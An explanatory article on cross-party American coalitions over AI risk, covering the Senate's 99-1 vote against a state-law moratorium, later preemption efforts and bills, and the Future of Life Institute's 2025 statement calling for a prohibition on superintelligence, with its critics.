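# Left-right coalitions on the risks of advanced AI

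## Who the coalitions bring together and what they are about

Left-right coalitions on the risks of advanced AI are alliances in which political opponents back the same text, vote or campaign. Most of them are American and date from 2025 or later. Some participants coordinate with each other, while others only appear on the same list. Their demands range from leaving states free to regulate AI companies to prohibiting superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

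Steve Bannon, chief strategist in Donald Trump's first White House, and Susan Rice, national security adviser to Barack Obama, both signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. CyberScoop named them as the two ends of the signatories' political range. Five months later, both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

Rice and Bannon criticized each other publicly in 2017. That January, Trump gave Bannon a seat on the National Security Council, which Rice had run until that month, and limited the attendance of the country's top military officer and its intelligence chief. Rice called the arrangement "stone cold crazy", Fortune (2017) reported. When Bannon lost the seat in April, he said that Rice had "operationalized" the council and that his job had been to reverse this, according to The Washington Times (2017). Trump said the same day that he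 thought Rice had committed a crime in her handling of surveillance reports on his associates. She denied acting for political purposes.

Agreement across this divide is rare in Congress too. In 2025 a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other in 85.3 per cent of recorded votes, according to Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026). The previous record since the series began in 1953 was 74.6 per cent. Votes on Trump's nominees inflate the figure somewhat, because it includes both the vote to end debate on a nominee and the vote to confirm, but party discipline was still tight. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, broke with them on just two of the votes that split the parties that year. A Republican who defies Trump over AI is also unusual. Where he took a position, 96 per cent of Senate Republicans and 95 per cent of House Republicans supported him, according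 to Roll Call's *Vote Studies 2025* (2026).

### The risks

The AI safety organisations worry most about loss of control, meaning that people might no longer be able to correct, stop or direct an advanced AI system. In late 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities, and that people could then lose control of the process, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, though it cited no survey.

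In cases of misuse, the AI does what its user wants, and the user wants to do harm, for instance by breaking into a computer network. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, distinguishes this "malicious use" from misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. His comment appears in Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute's announcement of its 2025 statement.

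The other risks have less to do with how capable the systems become. One is job loss, and unions also worry about how people who keep their jobs will be treated. In a letter to Congress, the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), unions and allied groups warned of discrimination and threats to workers' rights when employers adopt AI. The worry about children concerns chatbots that companies already sell. Endorsers of the 2026 declaration want firms to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and to stop exploiting children's emotional attachment to them. Concentration of power, in which a few companies or officials control systems that everyone else depends on, could happen even if the AI works as designed.

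Each risk needs its own remedy. Rules on chatbots for minors, for example, do not address a laboratory losing control of a model, and an off-switch does not help a clerk whose employer has replaced her. But a person can sign a broad statement while caring about only one item in it. Among the comments in Hardin, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote about extinction, while the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of AI that would "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. Mary Robinson, the former Irish president, wrote about human rights and dignity. The Future of Life Institute accommodated all of them by listing fears in the preamble, from economic obsolescence to extinction, and keeping the reasons out of the demand itself.

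The 2026 declaration is much longer, with 33 principles, and endorsing it does not imply agreement with every line. The Project Liberty Institute said in a note attached to its endorsement that some provisions on liability and competition still needed work. It is also hard to infer what signers fear from the demands they support. In a Future of Life Institute release, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person", a reason few union officials would have given. (Transhumanists want to use technology to alter or surpass human nature.)

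### The camps

The table sorts the main participants and their opponents into six camps. Most of those named in the first five rows endorsed the 2026 declaration.

| Camp | Examples | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Progressives and unions | Bernie Sanders; American Federation of Teachers; Public Citizen | Senator from Vermont; teachers' union; consumer advocacy group |
| Populist right | Steve Bannon; Josh Hawley; Glenn Beck | Host of the *War Room* podcast; Republican senator from Missouri; radio host and founder of Blaze Media |
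| Religious groups | Congress of Christian Leaders; Walter Kim; G20 Interfaith Forum Association | Christian association; president of the National Association of Evangelicals; interfaith body |
| Parents' groups | Parents RISE!; Blessed Mother Family Foundation; David's Legacy Foundation | Groups that campaign on children's safety |
| AI researchers and safety organisations | Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell; ControlAI | Two leading computer scientists; British campaign group |
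| Opponents: the tech right and the Trump administration | David Sacks; super PACs with money from the industry | Former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; political committees that may raise and spend without limit |

The populist right here means people on the right who distrust large technology companies as well as the state. The tech right consists of investors, executives and officials allied with Trump who want fast development and light regulation. Both groups look to Trump for support, and much of the conflict over AI policy takes place inside his party. The coalitions' opponents also include companies with no particular attachment to the right. The Philadelphia Inquirer lists Meta and OpenAI among the backers of super PACs that call the safety organisations "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress.

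Some people belong to two of these groups. Brendan Steinhauser helped to build the conservative Tea Party protest movement and ran a Republican senator's campaign. He now heads an AI safety organisation, the Alliance for Secure AI. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Shapira interviewed him and his wife Randan about their work to recruit Republicans, parents and faith leaders to the cause of AI safety. Such recruiters matter because conservative pastors are more likely to take a call from a Republican organiser than from a computer scientist in Berkeley.

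### From scientists' letters to political ones

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised both of the texts that Bannon and Rice signed. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and three others founded the non-profit in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its first open letter on AI, in January 2015, asked for research on making AI safe and beneficial, but not for restrictions. More than 150 people signed at the outset, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Even this mild letter was a compromise in a dispute among computer scientists that had little to do with party politics. Tegmark circulated it to find common ground between researchers who feared for human survival and colleagues such as Oren Etzioni, who thought that one-sided press coverage was damaging their field.

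In March 2023 FLI made a much more disruptive request in a new open letter, which called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No pause followed. Musk, who had also signed, later created his own AI laboratory, xAI, as Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports.

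That May, another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most advanced systems.

A few politicians signed the 2023 letters, including the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang in March and the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu in May. But the letters drew their authority from scientists and technology executives, whose agreement with one another needed no explanation. The most prominent criticism that year came from researchers such as Timnit Gebru, who objected that the March letter drew attention to a science-fiction scenario and away from harms that AI was already causing.

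By 2025 the lists of signatories had changed. The Future of Life Institute counted seven former members of Congress, from both parties, among the signatories of its October statement, alongside Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck and Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The center is an ally of the institute, and nobody seems to have measured breadth, but the names support its claim.

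The change was partly deliberate. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade persuading elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. Safety organisations then turned to the general public and began paying video makers and training influencers. One paid YouTube collaboration in 2025 brought ControlAI 1.6 million views, compared with about 8,000 for everything on its own channel in 2025 and 2026.

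Publicity about extinction cannot be the whole explanation, though. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. According to the Inquirer, a surge of populist anger in both parties at AI companies gave the safety organisations their opening. Their new allies had their own grievances and did not necessarily share their worst fears.

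FLI adapted to this with a 2026 declaration that covers children, monopolies and companies' legal liability as well as loss of control. It also added its name to the unions' letter on workers after the letter had gone to Congress. FLI wrote or commissioned the main texts and collected the signatures, so the range of signatories partly reflects its recruiting.

### Four forms of alliance

Some alliances between opponents require more of their members than others. In the loosest form, two groups campaign separately for the same goal. They may never meet, and neither is responsible for what the other says or does.

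Signing a joint statement requires somewhat more, because each signatory must accept a fixed text and being listed with everyone else who signs. The organiser brings the signatories together, so Bannon and Rice could both sign without speaking to each other.

When opponents share a platform, their own supporters can hold it against them. Sanders and Bannon both spoke at an event in Washington on 15 September 2026, which Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, took as a sign that AI is scrambling traditional alliances. The World Socialist Web Site, in *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), attacked Sanders and two union leaders for joining hands with "the fascist right". This criticism overstates how much the speakers had agreed on. Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, pointed out that the two men's policy proposals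 were far apart.

Sponsoring a bill together is the closest form of alliance. The two legislators have to agree on what the bill covers, which agency enforces it and what happens to a company that disobeys. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, did this with their AI Risk Evaluation Act. Members of Congress who cast the same vote can be in a close or loose alliance, depending on how much they arranged beforehand. A closer alliance does not necessarily achieve more, since two senators can agree on every clause of a bill that never reaches a vote.

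### Where the decisions fall

Congress has two chambers, a House of Representatives with 435 members and a Senate with 100, two from each state. Both must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A new bill normally goes first to a committee, and most bills get no further. The committee's chair belongs to the majority party and largely decides whether a bill moves forward.

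The president can act faster than Congress by issuing an executive order, which directs federal agencies and does not need a congressional vote. However, the next president can withdraw the order, and it cannot by itself repeal a state's law. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Sanders wants Congress to act, while Bannon prefers an order from Trump because legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while".

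The fifty states also make their own laws on matters such as consumer protection, employment and land use, and some have passed laws on AI. Congress can override these laws through preemption, the rule that valid federal law prevails over state law. An ordinary bill to do this usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Certain budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but senators may force votes on a long series of amendments before the final vote. In one such session in 2025, on Trump's tax and spending bill, the Senate held 43 recorded votes. Roll Call found that in 40 of them, a majority of Democrats and a majority of Republicans voted on opposite sides.

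## The Senate's 99-1 vote to let states regulate AI

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to delete a proposal that would have kept states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. (This moratorium would not have paused AI development.) Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, said the margin reflected how unpopular unregulated AI was with voters and legislators in both parties (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*). The weeks before the vote suggest a narrower conclusion. A very wide range of people objected to this proposal, mostly for reasons that had little to do with advanced AI, and many of the 99 senators joined them only once the outcome was clear.

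### From a ban to a condition on grants

House Republicans wrote the moratorium into Trump's budget bill in May 2025, and the House passed it as a flat ban on state regulation. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, took charge of it in the Senate. He had suggested the idea at a hearing that month. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold American firms back in competing with China. The White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed the moratorium. It was also the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip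 AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

The budget bill appealed to the ban's supporters because it needed only a simple majority. But the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions from such a bill if they do not affect the budget, or if their effect on it is merely incidental to some other purpose. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed out at the time that a flat ban on state AI laws was therefore unlikely to survive.

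Cruz's solution was to make the ban a condition of federal funding. His committee's text, released on 5 June, set aside $500 million for AI infrastructure and offered a share only to states that paused their AI rules, Roll Call (2025) reported. The money was to go through the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for expanding internet access. On 21 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that the provision complied with the Byrd rule, according to CFO Dive.

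This dealt with the procedural problem but created a political one. It was unclear whether a state that regulated AI would lose money only from the new fund or from BEAD as a whole, which had $42.45 billion, about 85 times as much. Cruz revised the text on 25 June, renaming the moratorium a "temporary pause", and said it did not target existing broadband money. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said it did. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) called this a $40 billion disagreement.

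A fact sheet on the Senate Commerce Committee's website set out the opponents' reading clause by clause. Washington had already allocated the BEAD money to the states, which would pass it on to broadband companies. The fact sheet argued that under the new text, no state could pass the money on until it certified that it was complying with the AI pause, even if it wanted none of the $500 million. It gave the example of Utah, which had an AI law in force and an allocation of $317 million. Insurance Journal (2025), by contrast, reported that the Senate version would only have excluded states that regulated AI from the new fund.

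Nobody had to settle the question, but the doubt alone hurt the moratorium. Even state officials with no strong views on AI had to build broadband, and groups opposed to the moratorium quickly warned them that the full $42 billion was at risk. Axios concluded that Cruz's tactic had "backfired".

### What the opponents wanted to protect

Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, and Cantwell held a press briefing on 18 June with their states' attorneys general, one from each party. Organisations opposed to the moratorium ranged from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress, according to Cantwell's office in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from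 Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

The governors objected on states' rights grounds. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary in his first term, led their letter to Congress. She wanted Congress to remove the moratorium and pass the rest of the bill, and afterwards she called the vote a win for Republican governors and for Trump's bill. The media ministry of the United Church of Christ, a liberal Protestant denomination, also wanted the moratorium removed, but it described the bill's other provisions as "devastating".

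Parents' groups cared about the state laws that protected children. Megan Garcia of Florida had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. In a letter to lawmakers, she wrote that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Blackburn shared this concern and also worried about the moratorium's effect on a law in her home state, Tennessee. The ELVIS Act, which Nashville's country music industry had championed, restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.

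Unions opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because they were worried about jobs. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents more than 40,000 workers, objected that states would be unable to protect people from automation in ports, warehouses and hospitals. Civil-rights groups also opposed the moratorium, according to *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025). It would have suspended laws such as Colorado's, which required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination.

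Advanced AI hardly came up. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell's office listed the state laws at risk, naming rules on robocalls, election deepfakes, chatbots that pass for people and software that landlords use to set rents. None dealt with loss of control over AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, based its case against the final version of the moratorium on children's safety and the ELVIS Act.

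Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, came closest to voicing the wider worry about advanced AI. She had voted for the moratorium in the House but later changed her mind, and at a hearing on 5 June she spoke of her generation's "incredible responsibility" for the future. After the Senate vote, she still mentioned federalism first, writing that "federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now" (The Markup, 2025).

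Some campaigners may still have had advanced AI in mind, since campaigners tend to use the arguments they expect to work on senators. Anyone who feared loss of control also had a practical reason to oppose the moratorium, because it would have blocked future state laws on that risk as well as existing laws on robocalls. California, New York and Illinois have since passed safety laws for the most advanced models.

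### The compromise that lasted a day

Blackburn was the moratorium's most outspoken Republican critic, so Cruz tried to win her over. On Sunday 29 June they announced a deal that cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The deal kept the link to broadband money. Communications Daily (2025) reported that Senate Republicans appeared closer to keeping the provision. Cruz said that Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement".

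Opponents objected to a qualification in the exceptions. Under the new wording, an exempt law had to be "generally applicable" and to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A law that bans fraud by any means might pass this test, but a law written specifically to restrict AI burdens AI by design, so a company could argue that it was not exempt. Americans for Responsible Innovation said that this argument applied even to the ELVIS Act, the law that Blackburn had most wanted to save.

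Cantwell's office made a similar point about robocalls. Some states have long restricted automatic dialling machines but not people who dial by hand. These laws treat machines differently from people, so they are not generally applicable and would have lost their protection.

According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a coalition of more than 130 organisations added that states would have to prove their laws imposed no such burden, which would tie them up in litigation. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, thought the deal "dangerously worse" than the ten-year version in one respect, because it would have stopped courts from applying even long-standing common law to abuses of AI if this burdened technology companies too much. These were opponents' readings of an untested text, and some were probably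 worst cases. But the phrase was vague enough to give companies plenty to argue about in court, and the deal's sponsors had only a day to defend it.

Conservative commentators, including Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, a lawyer and Trump ally, also turned against the moratorium. Blackburn therefore faced pressure from her own side as well as from unions and consumer groups. On Monday Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, filed an amendment to delete the whole provision. That night, less than 24 hours after announcing her deal, Blackburn abandoned it and joined them. Susan Collins of Maine, another Republican, also joined them.

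In a statement that Hendrix reproduces, Blackburn said the language could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She also said Congress should not block the states until it had passed preemptive federal laws on children's safety and online privacy, so she was not against preemption itself. Cantwell said the vote would allow the two parties to work on a national framework. The two senators agreed that Congress should not take power from the states without replacing state laws with federal ones, but this left open what an acceptable federal law would look like.

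### How much the tally proves

After Blackburn backed out of the compromise, Cruz withdrew it, urged his colleagues to delete the moratorium and voted to delete it himself. He had not changed his mind about state AI laws. He blamed "outside interests" for the defeat and listed China, California's Democratic governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups" among those who had hated the moratorium. Brown and O'Brien noted that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed it.

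Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and the Democrats were united, so four Republican defections were enough for a majority to strike the provision. Four Republican senators, including Blackburn, had vocally opposed it from the beginning, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. News From The States reported that Josh Hawley of Missouri, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin were also likely to vote against it.

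Cruz claimed that his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed, which is hard to check. Some other critics might have voted to strike the provision anyway, while others might have accepted terms that satisfied her. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, also said that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. A vote on the compromise would probably have been close, and a narrow win for either side would have reflected Senate opinion better than 99 to 1 does.

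Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, Republicans had little reason to defend the provision, and dropping it would help their leaders collect votes for the tax bill. The Senate then passed the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House still had to approve the Senate's version, and Greene and others there had said they would not support it with the AI language in. The bill passed the House by four votes. A Republican senator could therefore have voted to strike the moratorium simply to protect Trump's tax cuts.

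Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote on the other side, and his vote is no easier to interpret. He opposed the broader bill and had just announced that he would not seek re-election, which he said gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes".

The governors' letter is better evidence of a real coalition than the 99-1 vote. Most Republican governors signed it while White House advisers were backing the moratorium and before anyone knew who would win. The same is true of the Republican attorneys general and state legislators. They all took a position that could have hurt them politically. But they were also defending their own powers, and their opposition is weak evidence of how they wanted to use those powers.

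### Preemption by executive order

Supporters of preemption soon tried again. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised in July to keep working on it. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The effort produced no preemption law, and on 11 December Trump acted without Congress.

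His executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and set out what agencies should do until one existed. The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would then lose BEAD money for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants.

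The order used the same broadband programme that had caused trouble for Cruz, but this time senators could not strike the condition because it was not in a bill. The order also made some concessions to the coalition of 2025. Trump's advisers were to draft a federal law to replace state ones, but leave in place state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and governments' own use of AI. There was no separate exception for artists, although the order called for a national framework to respect copyright. These limits applied only to the proposed legislation, not to the task force's lawsuits.

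Alan Butler, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC, a civil liberties group, had also opposed the moratorium. Butler has objected to each later step, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House published the framework for legislation that the order had promised. On 1 July, a year after the Senate vote, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

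None of this had repealed a state law by late November 2026, but it may have influenced some. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act. The state replaced it with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled, though the lawsuits may not have been the cause.

The White House intervened more directly in Utah. In February it wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, and it died in the Senate. Fiefia then challenged a sitting Republican state senator in a primary and won with 69.5 per cent of the vote, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported. The administration could evidently help to stop a Republican's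 bill, but his stand did not ruin him with Republican voters. (A single primary cannot show how much AI had to do with it.)

### The federal bills of 2026

The next proposal came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to disclose safety information and report serious incidents, and in return it would have restricted state AI legislation for three years. This answered part of the 2025 objection, since Congress would have set some rules of its own.

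On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the technology industry would use it in court to strike down state measures. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attempt but thought that "the states should continue to lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which had campaigned against the moratorium the year before, was more critical, saying the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

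Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, and by September it had three sponsors from each party. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas that concern catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the kind of law the bill targets. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI.

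The bill would thus spare much of what people had fought for in 2025 but override the state laws closest to the concerns of AI safety organisations. A governor or parents' group might reasonably accept this. For someone worried about losing control of AI, whether the bill is acceptable depends on how strong the federal rules are. The 2025 campaign did not have to consider the strength of federal rules, because the moratorium offered no federal protections.

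Fiefia makes roughly the same division. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, he said that states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He also plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, which partly overlaps with the federal one, and he rejected a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes the exchange.

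The industry's case for preemption has not changed much since 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The count of laws is better evidence for the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state rules, although many of the 131 may not apply to most companies.

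After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, Trahan published a new outline on 19 November that would turn the FRONTIER Act's ceiling into a floor. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does, and only weaker laws would be preempted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. A floor would remove the main objection of state legislators and groups such as EPIC, but companies would still face different rules in different states, which they wanted preemption to end.

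The new version still had no full text by early December. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate from January, four short of the 60 needed to end debate, and Trump could veto whatever they pass. At the December panel, Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident of a comprehensive one. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, expected some federal action but questioned how much it would cover.

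## The 2025 statement against superintelligence and a parallel British campaign

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It deals only with advanced AI, which few opponents of the state-law moratorium had mentioned. In one sentence, it calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and there is also "strong public buy-in".

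The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, soon reported more than 29,000, and the Center for AI Safety later reported more than 50,000. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's count was 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's June 2026 list of open letters appears to give 134,015, with no explanation of the difference. The figure of 71,390 is safer because it appears beside the text people signed.

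### A text that opponents could sign

FLI left agencies, penalties and treaties out of the demand, so signatories did not have to agree on who would enforce the prohibition or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They did not have to agree on a reason for it either, since each camp can find one of its own fears in the preamble.

| Camp | Some of the signatories | What they can find in the text |
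|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Yoshua Bengio; Geoffrey Hinton; Stuart Russell | Extinction and loss of control |
| Populist right | Steve Bannon; Glenn Beck | Lost freedoms; a public veto over technology companies |
| Democrats and progressives | Susan Rice; Representative Don Beyer of Virginia | Economic obsolescence; civil liberties |
| Religious leaders | Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, both evangelicals; Paolo Benanti, an adviser to the pope on AI | Human dignity |
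| National security officials | Mike Mullen, formerly the country's top military officer | Risks to national security |
| Business people and celebrities | Richard Branson; Prince Harry and Meghan; will.i.am | Praise for useful AI tools |

The last column is partly guesswork for the populist right, because Hardin quoted neither Bannon nor Beck in FLI's announcement. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, wrote there that superintelligence without safeguards could be "the ultimate expression of human hubris", a reason many conservatives would recognise. Moore, who has advised Trump, called its creation immoral as well as dangerous. Kim was more cautious and objected to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters", which implies he might accept superintelligence with them.

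On the left, Beyer wrote that AI would not live up to its promise unless developers and policymakers considered the risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who also signed, collected this and other comments in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Among the scientists, Bengio wanted research on systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", and he wanted the public to have a stronger say in the decisions.

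The signatories disagreed on whether they were asking for a ban. Russell said the proposal simply required adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In the same announcement, Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. The two conditions allow both readings. Russell can treat them as a safety standard that a company might one day meet, while someone who thinks superintelligence is always wrong can sign expecting that the public will never agree to it.

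The second condition also appeals to people who distrust the companies. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complained that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". Progressives who want democratic control of industry and populists who resent Silicon Valley can both agree with him.

The statement was also easy to sign because its preamble starts with the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, and signatories did not have to renounce any existing product. Moore wanted to develop such tools rapidly, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that they could deliver AI's benefits without superintelligence.

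FLI's announcement does not name anyone who declined to sign. The most obvious absentees are the AI company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. All three signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, but FLI did not list them among its prominent signatories in 2025. It did not list Elon Musk either, although he had signed its 2023 letter and was one of its early backers, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Bannon, Tech Icons Join Call to Halt Superintelligent AI Development*.

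The 2023 statement had contained no specific demands of them, whereas the new one would have prohibited superintelligence, which, according to FLI's preamble, many leading companies were openly trying to build. Competition may also have deterred them. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the Labour peer Lord Hunt recounts that Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same.

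### The critics and their answers

The statement's loose wording helped attract signatories but also drew the most serious criticism. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House earlier that year, called the statement counterproductive. He said that any version a government could carry out "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's argument and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz thought the label unfair because the statement does not ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI.

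Scott Alexander, another blogger, replied that people can first declare what they want and work out the details once they know others want it too. Tegmark compared the statement to early demands to ban child labour, which campaigners made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered, reasonably, that restrictions on child labour are much easier to implement. Inspectors can see children working in a factory, but they would have no agreed test for whether a model is about to become superintelligent.

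FLI's definitions of superintelligence are inconsistent. The preamble describes it as significantly outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the announcement says only "most". A system that beat everyone at 60 per cent of tasks would meet the second definition but probably not the first. This difference would matter a great deal to a company facing prosecution, though it hardly matters to someone signing a petition.

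The two conditions are also hard to measure. FLI did not say who would declare a scientific consensus or what poll result would count as buy-in, though it published a favourable poll with the statement. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met such criteria, and suspected they were an excuse to hold back AI more or less forever. A consensus could also take a very long time because AI researchers disagree about how worrying superintelligence is, as The Decoder reported in *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

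Ball disliked the conditions more than the prohibition. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", but he could not see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had assumed that FLI added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe and preferred to ask whether developers had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. That standard is more realistic, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

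Ball also objected that a prohibition would have to be global, because if one country stopped, another could carry on. Ball feared that enforcing it everywhere could create a dangerous global organisation with essentially unchecked power. Mowshowitz replied that these were not the only two choices. Another participant in the argument pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power like this.

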